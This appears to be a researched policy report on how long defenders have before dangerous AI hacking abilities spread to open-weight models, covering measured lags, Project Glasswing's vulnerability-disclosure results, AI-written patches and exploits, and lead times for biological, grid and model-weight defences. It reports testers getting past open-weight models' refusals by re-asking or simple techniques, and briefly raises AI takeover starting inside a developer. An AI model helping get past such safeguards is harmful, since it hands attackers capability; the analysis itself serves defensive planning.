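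Toner does not apply the argument to AI takeover. Misuse by terrorists becomes likely only once a capability has spread beyond its first developer, which leaves some time to prepare. But an AI system could escape human control inside the company that built it, before anyone else has a copy. People also have long experience adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

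### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers can measure the part of the buffer that comes from delayed spread. They usually take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performed as well, and count the time between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI has published estimates for general capability and for hacking, the latter in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

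| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

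Some of the variation comes from the skill that each test measures. AISI's range of four to seven months describes a single model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. A long attack requires a model to keep to a plan as well as to hack, and AISI could not tell which of the two had held GLM-5.2 back. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

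The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka found that the model matched a closed model that was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until a strong open-weight model comes out, then drops. Epoch AI's four months is an average over these rises and falls, while the lag on the day of a release is at a low point.

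A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from before those gains. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but in July a British and American study gave it a score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

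Whether there is a lag at all can depend on the test. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat the leading closed models at finding known security flaws but trailed them at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Old tests are particularly misleading, because once open and closed models both score near 100%, a test can no longer show how far apart they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every model on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular era.

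Defenders often care less about a model's average score than about whether attackers can now do a particular thing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, takes this approach. It describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic at first gave that model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. About five months later, the paper found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is longer, at six to seven months, but it reflects the model's overall hacking score, and a model can acquire one dangerous skill before it catches up on the rest.

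The most recent evidence suggests that April's jump spread about as quickly as earlier gains. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), AISI compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier of June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was around five months. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, while the models anyone can download have become considerably better at hacking.

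For hacking, defenders can reasonably plan on a lag of four to seven months. The true lag behind the frontier may be longer because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That extra time helps defenders only if the companies tell them what those models can do.

The buffer also ends sooner for some attackers than for others. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a gaming graphics card holds. A criminal group could rent suitable machines at once, but a teenager with a gaming computer would have to wait for a smaller model with the same capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models that run on such a card trail the frontier by a year or less.

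### Can developers delay the spread?

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. The weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out roughly three months apart. If the score had risen steadily between the two releases, the cuts would have set the model back by about two weeks. The last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain, so the real delay could be somewhat longer.

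The effect was probably small because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix bugs in a large program already has most of the skill it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot was trying to make its model better at programming. The company's restraint also did little to limit attackers' options because, by Moonshot's own count, the Chinese company DeepSeek already had an open model that solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Attackers can use whichever model suits them best, so the buffer ends when the least cautious of the capable developers publishes its model's weights. Cuts of this kind would achieve more if every developer made them.

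Training a model to refuse harmful requests does even less once its weights are public, because users can train the refusals away again, though they may not need to. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, but all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but a closed model does have an advantage here because its developer can watch for misuse and ban users.

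Restricting access before release can give defenders a little time. In mid-August, Axios reported that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3. By 17 September, CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model. Those partners had about a month's head start, which is long enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to replace a hospital's computer systems.

### The same lag when progress is faster

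A lag in months can be converted into a gap in capability. Suppose the capability of the best closed models doubles every *d* months, and open-weight models reach each level *L* months later. By the time an open-weight model catches up with a given closed model, the frontier has doubled a further *L/d* times, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L/d*)

If capability doubles every 8 months, a four-month lag is half a doubling, so the best closed model is about 1.4 (2^0.5) times as capable as the best open one. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, the same lag makes the closed model about 1.8 times as capable.

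Researchers often measure a model's capability by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. Mozilla combines its 4.4-month lag with a doubling time of 5.5 months, which puts closed models ahead of open ones by a factor of 1.74. When closed models can do tasks that take a person twelve hours, open ones can do tasks that take about seven. For hacking, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research found that the length of tasks that models can do has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the faster rate, AISI's lag of four to seven months corresponds to a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

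Faster progress therefore widens the capability gap without giving anyone more time. The wider gap helps some kinds of defence, because people with access to the newest models can use them to find flaws that attackers' older models would miss. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. But a hospital that needs five months to test and install new software will need that long however fast AI progresses.

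The calculation assumes that the lag stays the same when progress accelerates. If open-weight developers instead stayed behind by a constant factor, the lag would shrink. With Mozilla's factor of 1.74, halving the doubling time from 5.5 to 2.75 months would cut the lag from 4.4 months to 2.2. The lag could also grow if leading companies used private AI systems to speed up research that their followers still did largely by hand. AISI's results from July and December support a constant lag, since it barely changed while the frontier advanced sharply. But these results cover less than a year, and Mozilla finds that open models, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, have been improving faster than closed ones.

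### When is a defence ready in time?

A defence's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works at scale. A defence is ready in time if its lead time is shorter than the buffer. The buffer is the warning time before the first model has the dangerous capability, plus the lag before the capability becomes widely available.

Suppose testers foresee that closed models will be able to break into a common type of banking software in three months, and open-weight models follow five months later. Defenders then have a buffer of eight months. A bank that needs six months to replace the software will finish with two months to spare if it starts at once. If its directors take three months to agree on the budget, it will finish a month late. A project that takes three years, as some biological and physical protections may, would need more than two and a half years of warning before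 the first closed model had the capability.

Earlier warning could therefore lengthen the buffer the most. Developers have added only weeks to the lag, whereas a good forecast could add a year or more of warning. But acting on a forecast means spending money on a danger that no model yet poses, and some forecasts will be wrong.

Toner accepts that even a well-used buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no lag. Toner also doesn't "particularly like our chances" if very fast progress brings several new threats within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Each defence might then pass the test on its own, but the same security engineers, officials and budgets would have to deliver all of them at once.

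## What did cyber defenders do with their head start in 2026?

Cyber defence is the first field in which selected defenders had a dangerous AI capability months before attackers could download it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of mostly American organisations in April 2026, about five months before an open-weight model showed similar abilities. Software security has unusually good public records, so outsiders can partly check what defenders did with this adaptation buffer. Large technology firms found and fixed far more flaws in their own products. Volunteers who maintain free software received thousands of reports and had patched about one in eight by November.

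### Who got access

Anthropic announced its programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. They could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic added more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch, IBM in May and about 150 others in June. Given a piece of software and a short instruction, Mythos Preview looks for likely weak points, checks whether each is real and writes up what it finds. This work used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

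In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI gives qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model enhanced for security work, and argues for broad distribution with graduated safeguards. A small programme leaves out most of the organisations that attackers target, but expanding it makes it harder to police and gives dishonest applicants more chances to get in.

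In August Anthropic took a step towards wider access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5, the successor model, would scan code for Claude Security customers. These customers receive the model's findings but don't use it directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

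### What the firms with access achieved

The most careful evidence on Glasswing comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk used CVEs, the international identifiers given to publicly disclosed software flaws. The data cover all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in a Chinese national database.

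Mosk compared the growth rate of disclosures at 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with the rate at 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing at any point. If Chinese firms' disclosures had stayed level while Glasswing firms' doubled, Mosk would attribute the doubling to access. This inference is valid only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing.

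The estimated effect is 0.784 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, firms with access disclosed roughly 119% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or about 36 more per firm each month. With only 13 firms the estimate is imprecise, and a test that relies solely on the differences among them gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 240%. Mosk also varied the comparison:

| Comparison | Period | Change in disclosures |
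|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | +119% |
| 27 larger, named Chinese firms | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | about +90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for a separate trend at Glasswing firms | Jan 2024 to Sep 2026 | +99% |
| 267 Chinese firms, separating out the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 | Oct 2025 to Sep 2026 | +63% |
| 26 large firms outside China without access at launch | Oct 2025 to May 2026 | +40% |
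| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | −3% |

The pretend launch checks the method, and it correctly shows almost no effect. The gap between the 40% figure and the main result is probably mostly due to the short period the 40% covers. That comparison has to stop in May, before some of the 26 firms may have gained access themselves, and in the comparison with Chinese firms, too, the effect was only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second. The gap would otherwise be a serious challenge to the main result, because the 26 firms include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which resemble the Glasswing firms much more than a Chinese router maker does.

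The 63% figure is harder to dismiss. Chinese firms lacked all of Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.6, which other customers could use from February. Some of the doubling may therefore come from having any good American model, rather than Mythos in particular. But partners were already trying Mythos in March, so some of the findings attributed to Opus in this calculation may have come from Mythos. An increase of between 60% and 120% seems a fair estimate.

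The extra flaws were worth finding, since disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, roughly doubled, so the model was finding more than easy-to-find crashes. The firms were not just clearing a backlog of old reports, because the number of disclosures that had waited more than three months hardly changed, and the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

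In Mosk's data, the firms' own teams published about 4 of their discoveries per firm each month before they had access to Mythos and 32 afterwards, which is the clearest sign that Mythos helped. But reports by outsiders, who had no access to it, rose from 18 to 54, a larger absolute increase. Most of that rise came from people with no credited discoveries in 2024. They may have been using public AI models to look for flaws in the products with the highest rewards. If so, part of the apparent effect of Glasswing came from AI tools that anyone could buy.

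After the launch, researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code shifted towards other companies' products. Those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterwards, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. The decline may have begun before the launch, so Glasswing probably explains only some of it. Still, the shift would spread some of the benefit to firms that never had the model.

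China's disclosure rules are another possible source of error. Vendors there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and an unannounced tightening in April would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. The number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month.

Finding more flaws did not visibly slow the repairs. Mosk measured this with data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors and records when each fix ships. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system, who had no access to Mythos, still passed on the firms' fixes after a median of one day.

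These measures leave out flaws that are still secret. The estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the roughly 50 partners then in the programme had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month. A large backlog of undisclosed flaws could have built up even if those that were disclosed had been handled as quickly as before.

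### Did attackers use the extra disclosures?

Publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look, and many users install fixes late. Doubling the number of disclosures could therefore have helped attackers more than defenders.

The early evidence is mildly reassuring. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change in the comparison with the 26 large firms. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's new flaws within three months, both before and after the launch.

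Mosk attributes the falling share to dilution. If attackers exploit 7 of 350 published flaws, the share is 2%. If firms publish 700 and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to 1%, even though the number of exploited flaws is the same. So Glasswing firms were publishing flaws that attackers had not found before publication and did not use afterwards. There is no evidence yet that the programme reduced attacks, and the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

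To prevent attacks, defenders would have to find the flaws that attackers were about to use, which should reduce the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the public knows of them). That number has not fallen, but the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of those used by September before Mythos was available. An effect may take longer to appear.

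Attackers left the new flaws alone even though a standard scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones and working demonstration code for flaws in these products became more common roughly in line with disclosures. One explanation Mosk offers is that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets. That protection would be fragile, because cheap open-weight models add to attackers' capacity. The exploitation data cover only flaws published no later than August, so they are little help in understanding the attacks that followed in October.

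### Why open-source repairs lagged

By November, only 217 of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported were marked "fixed", according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck has some commercial interest in the matter because it sells information about software flaws, but it took the figures from Anthropic's public ledger. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

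The ledger covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, and excludes the flaws that Microsoft or Google found in their own products. Its largest number is a count of "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone has checked them. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of these to maintainers, who cannot fix problems they don't know about.

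Anthropic also counts 629 repairs, nearly three times VulnCheck's figure of 217. VulnCheck counted the individual ledger entries marked as fixed, whereas Anthropic (2026) counts every reported flaw for which it knows a fix has since been released. VulnCheck has itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low. The true number is probably closer to 629, which is still small.

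Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a mailing list on open-source security, preserved the ledger's totals from May. Together with Anthropic's count of candidates at the time, they show how the backlog has changed:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
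| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in five months, though Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total, which raises the share a little. But over the same period, the number of reported flaws grew by more than six for every flaw that maintainers patched.

Bugs wait in two queues, first to be reported and then to be patched. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report all the real ones. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, and at least 3,000 of those were still waiting for a patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send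 reports more slowly.

To get round the first queue, Anthropic now sends many findings without an independent check directly to maintainers, who are already overloaded and now have to do the checking themselves. VulnCheck cites curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, curl's maintainers judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. By contrast, the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Both rates can be right, because the firms count a real bug as confirmed even if it duplicates a known one or the maintainers consider it harmless.

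So Mosk's result and the ledger are compatible. Microsoft can assign paid engineers to a flaw in Windows, decide which repairs come first and send the fix to users itself. The maintainer of a small open-source library may work on it unpaid at weekends and must first check whether the unrequested report is correct. Anthropic saw the same contrast when business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. The open-source programme had produced 97 patches in total by then.

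In Mosk's data, disclosures by the Linux Foundation, the only Glasswing partner devoted to open-source projects, averaged about 9 a month before the launch and 9.5 from June to September, while Google's rose from 70 to 671. A shortage of people to handle reports would produce this pattern, although a single organisation is weak evidence.

### Can AI write the repairs?

If people are too slow to patch the flaws AI finds, AI might write the patches too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested this in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 make thousands of attempts to patch six serious flaws. They chose flaws whose repairs involved several parts of a program, and which had been disclosed so recently that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

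1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of the LLM-written patches removed the flaw without damaging anything else. Another 20% removed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 54% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. Correct guidance about the cause and the repair raised the rate of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%.

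Each attempt cost $2 to $3, so a clean patch cost about $10 on average. But each clean patch came with roughly three bad ones, and telling them apart takes someone who knows the program. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to it but left the underlying weakness in place. Cheap patches of this quality could lengthen a maintainer's queue.

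The results probably understate what AI can do about ordinary flaws. 1Password picked hard cases, did not test Mythos, and later accepted that its limits on tools and spending may have held the models back. In response, Anthropic advised teams to run and test each patch, rather than only inspect the code as many do, and to leave the final decision to experts. For now, the slowest step in the process therefore still depends on skilled people.

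### From a published fix to a protected user

A fix protects only those who install it. During the patch gap, the time between a fix's public release and its installation, an attacker can study the fix to learn what flaw it corrects. This used to take rare expertise, so few attackers could do it before users installed the fix.

Ament, Edelman and Barry tested for Epoch AI whether an open-weight model could now turn published security fixes into working attacks (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). Using GLM-5.3, they succeeded against all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Similar spending on Google's Chrome produced no working attack. Attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a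 second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired, so later attempts should be harder.

Closed models can do this without seeing the source code. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. SecurityWeek reported that all eight Windows attacks were ready within 18 hours. An organisation typically takes seven days to get a Windows patch to 90% of its machines.

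Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but this helps less than one might expect. If fixes became public evenly through the week and all went out in the next release, about five in seven would be public for more than two days before release, longer than any of Epoch AI's successful attempts took. Shorter release cycles would help, as would keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship, which Ament and colleagues also recommend.

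Most organisations are much slower than browser makers. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before. A security firm quoted in the article watched an attacker produce a working attack nine hours after a flaw became public and aim it at government customers. Attackers have always ignored most flaws, so a company could often safely wait 43 days. Waiting becomes riskier if each attack takes little effort to build.

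### The attacks of autumn 2026

Official warnings in December suggest that attackers had begun to use AI on a larger scale. The FBI said they had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, also reports that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators.

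*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses for defenders to watch for. The FBI's recommendations included human approval for payments and automatic containment of intrusions, the latter presumably because a human team may respond too late.

The timing fits the spread of open-weight models, since GLM-5.3 was publicly available by mid-September, but this is weak evidence about the cause. The FBI named no attackers or victims, and neither agency gave a count that could be compared with earlier years. Outages at several American agencies had alarmed people in the preceding weeks, but officials blamed most of them on technical faults. The warnings also do not show that Glasswing failed, because nobody knows how many more attacks would have succeeded without the partners' repairs.

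### Getting help to the defenders who need it most

Ee and Kraprayoon argued in June that a head start would be wasted if only the strongest defenders could use it. They use the term "differential access" to mean shaping who gets advanced AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. This involves both keeping models away from criminals and making sure that hospitals, water utilities and ports can use them. They found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for the latter.

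Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use while lockdowns slowed the virus. Since nobody can protect everything within months, governments would start with services such as water, electricity and communications, and with software on which many of them depend. One shortcut is to equip the security and cloud companies that already serve thousands of smaller customers.

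The next step, which they call translation, is turning a capable model into a tool that works in a particular setting. A hospital cannot let an AI system restart machines on a ward to install a patch. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building digital replicas of hospitals to test the tools. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give security firms a reason to build for customers they now neglect.

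Distribution comes last. Many of these organisations have few technical staff, and training more would take longer than a few months, even if the salaries were generous. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside these organisations, perhaps through a national service programme.

The evidence since June mostly supports their diagnosis. Well-staffed firms with their own code did well, and defences failed where people had to check, write or install a fix. Their timetable was less accurate. They expected open-weight models to trail by about eight months, but AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking. Training engineers and building replicas of hospitals would take most or all of that time, so to finish soon enough, a programme would have to start before a new model is released, based on a forecast.

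They acknowledge that restricted access also has drawbacks. It delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The security of some excluded organisations affects everyone. Mosk notes that the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers assemble into large networks of infected devices. Excluding the makers of those devices denies a rival country a powerful tool, but it also leaves flaws unrepaired in equipment that attackers can use against American hospitals.

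### What carries over to other fields

Ee and Kraprayoon expect that in other fields, too, the danger will come from change that arrives faster than institutions can absorb it. Defenders in those fields will probably also use a head start unevenly. A company that owns the vulnerable product and employs the people who can repair it will act quickly in any field, but where thousands of organisations must each act, a few months of early access will reach only some of them.

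In other respects software is an unusually easy case. Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, so a model that is good at attacking is immediately useful for defence. In biology, a model that could design a dangerous virus would not necessarily supply a vaccine, and nobody can patch the human immune system in advance. Companies took six weeks to install critical software fixes, even though a fix costs almost nothing to copy. Vaccines, masks and air filters have to be manufactured. Five months of warning would therefore help much less against a biological threat than it helped Microsoft.

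Software defenders can also learn from failure, because they face attacks every day, most of the damage is recoverable, and public records let someone like Mosk measure within months whether a policy is working. Defenders against a pandemic might get only one attempt. Restricting outsiders' access would do even less against an AI takeover that began inside the developer.

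## Which defences take too long to build?

Most defences against engineered pandemics, war and the theft of AI models take far longer to build than a software fix, because they depend on factories, building work and official approval. Governments could have some of them in place within two years, while others would take more than ten. When advanced AI arrives therefore affects which defences people will have, as well as how much protection.

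### Where a defence can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by the point at which they interrupt a harm. In its account, someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and governments can act on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse requests or by keeping it private. Adaptation reduces the damage from a capability that has already spread. It includes avoidance, which makes dangerous use harder or more costly; defence, which stops that use from causing the initial harm; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

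Suppose a terrorist uses AI to design a virus. A DNA supplier that refuses the terrorist's order is practising avoidance. If the terrorist gets the DNA elsewhere and releases the virus in an office, filters and germ-killing lamps are a defence, because they may remove it before anyone breathes it in. If people fall ill, masks for nurses and a detection network that raises the alarm are remedies. A vaccine can be a defence or a remedy, depending on whether people receive it before or after the outbreak begins.

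The same scheme covers other dangers. Strengthening a power grid against hackers is defence, while backup generators and drills for restarting the grid are remedies. Nuclear submarines belong under avoidance, because the threat of retaliation deters attacks. Protecting a model's weights against theft comes earlier than all of these, because it stops the capability from spreading to another state.

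The effects of these layers multiply. If avoidance, defence and remedy each independently removed half of a danger, an eighth of it would remain. If the slowest layer were not ready, a quarter would remain.

### Masks, medicines and clean air

When Covid-19 arrived, the US government's emergency stockpile held about 13 million N95 masks, which filter out about 95% of airborne particles, according to Fortune (2020). That was enough to give one in four of the country's roughly 50 million essential workers a mask for a single day. The government placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020 and did not expect large deliveries until the end of April.

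Two years of emergency buying increased the stockpile roughly fortyfold, to about 540 million masks by 2022. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, calculates in *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* that this would last essential workers only about ten days, at one mask a day.

Reusable respirators would do much better. They cost $20 to $40 each and last for thousands of shifts, so one for every essential worker would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. *Public Health Preparedness*, a review by the federal government's auditors at GAO, reports that the US health department committed at least three times as much, $6.1 billion, to Covid supplies for the stockpile in 2020 and 2021. If manufacturers could keep up, a government that ordered respirators now could have most of them within two years.

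If advanced AI arrives late, a country has more time to stockpile protective equipment, but it might not maintain that stock for twenty years. In 2006 the US Congress paid for supplies against an influenza pandemic. The country used much of that stock in the 2009 outbreak, and by 2020 it had nearly run out. Leaving out Covid money, protective equipment made up about 0.1% of the national stockpile's purchases from 2015 to 2021, while products against anthrax and smallpox made up about three-quarters. By August 2025 the United States was again relying on foreign manufacturers for most of its protective equipment, Healthcare Brew (2025) reported. Stored equipment also expires. Respirator facepieces often keep for ten years and filters for five, so a stock bought in 2027 would need new filters three times before 2046.

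Medicines take longer, even when the product already exists. In 2013 a US agency paid the maker of a silver-coated bandage to study new uses for it, including on burns from chemical weapons. Regulators approved it for mustard gas burns in 2019. The agency bought some for the stockpile in 2015, while the studies were still under way, so a medicine can be partly useful before approval. But in 2021 the stockpile's managers had still identified no treatment to fill five of the categories of countermeasure on their list. Planning is slow too. The stockpile's reviews guide purchases three years ahead, and officials completed none in 2017, 2018 or 2019. In July 2021 the stockpile still held less than the recommended quantity of most products in the 2016 review.

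A broad-spectrum vaccine or drug would work against whole families of viruses, including viruses that nobody has seen. Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, but their developers had a known target, years of earlier research on related viruses and a pandemic in which to run trials. Developers of a broad-spectrum vaccine would have none of these advantages for a virus that does not yet exist. Researchers have pursued a universal influenza vaccine for decades without success, so ten years may not be enough.

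Screening DNA orders should be much quicker to set up. Many suppliers already compare orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and the main task left is to make the rest do it. One country could plausibly manage that in one to three years, though a determined buyer could then order from abroad. Screening may also become less useful as laboratories acquire their own machines for making DNA.

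A pathogen detection network has to find new viruses as well as known ones. The PCR tests used for Covid-19 copy a known genetic sequence, so they miss a new one. A network would instead have to read all the genetic material in samples from places such as sewage works and airports, and identify anything unfamiliar that was spreading. Equipping laboratories, training staff and agreeing who acts on an alarm might take three to five years for a whole country. Monitoring at a few large airports could start much sooner and would still provide some warning.

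Germ-killing ultraviolet light and air filters can work against a virus nobody has identified, but installing them widely would take years because there are so many buildings. The United States has roughly six million commercial buildings, and if installers fitted 10,000 a week, they would need more than eleven years to finish. Starting with hospitals, schools and public transport would bring much of the benefit earlier.

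### Power grids, model weights and submarines

Hardening infrastructure is also piecemeal. A water company can install manual controls in months, but electricity companies often wait two years or more for a single large transformer, and replacing old control systems across a whole grid could take five to fifteen years. Meanwhile, the systems that need protection are changing, so a ten-year programme that began today would have to protect equipment its planners have not yet seen. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks it brings.

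The goal for protecting model weights is Security Level 5 (SL5), a standard meant to withstand the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and methods well ahead of public knowledge. Stopping such an attacker would require a network with no outside connection, shielded buildings, closely vetted staff and chips that protect a model even if someone takes over the computer around them.

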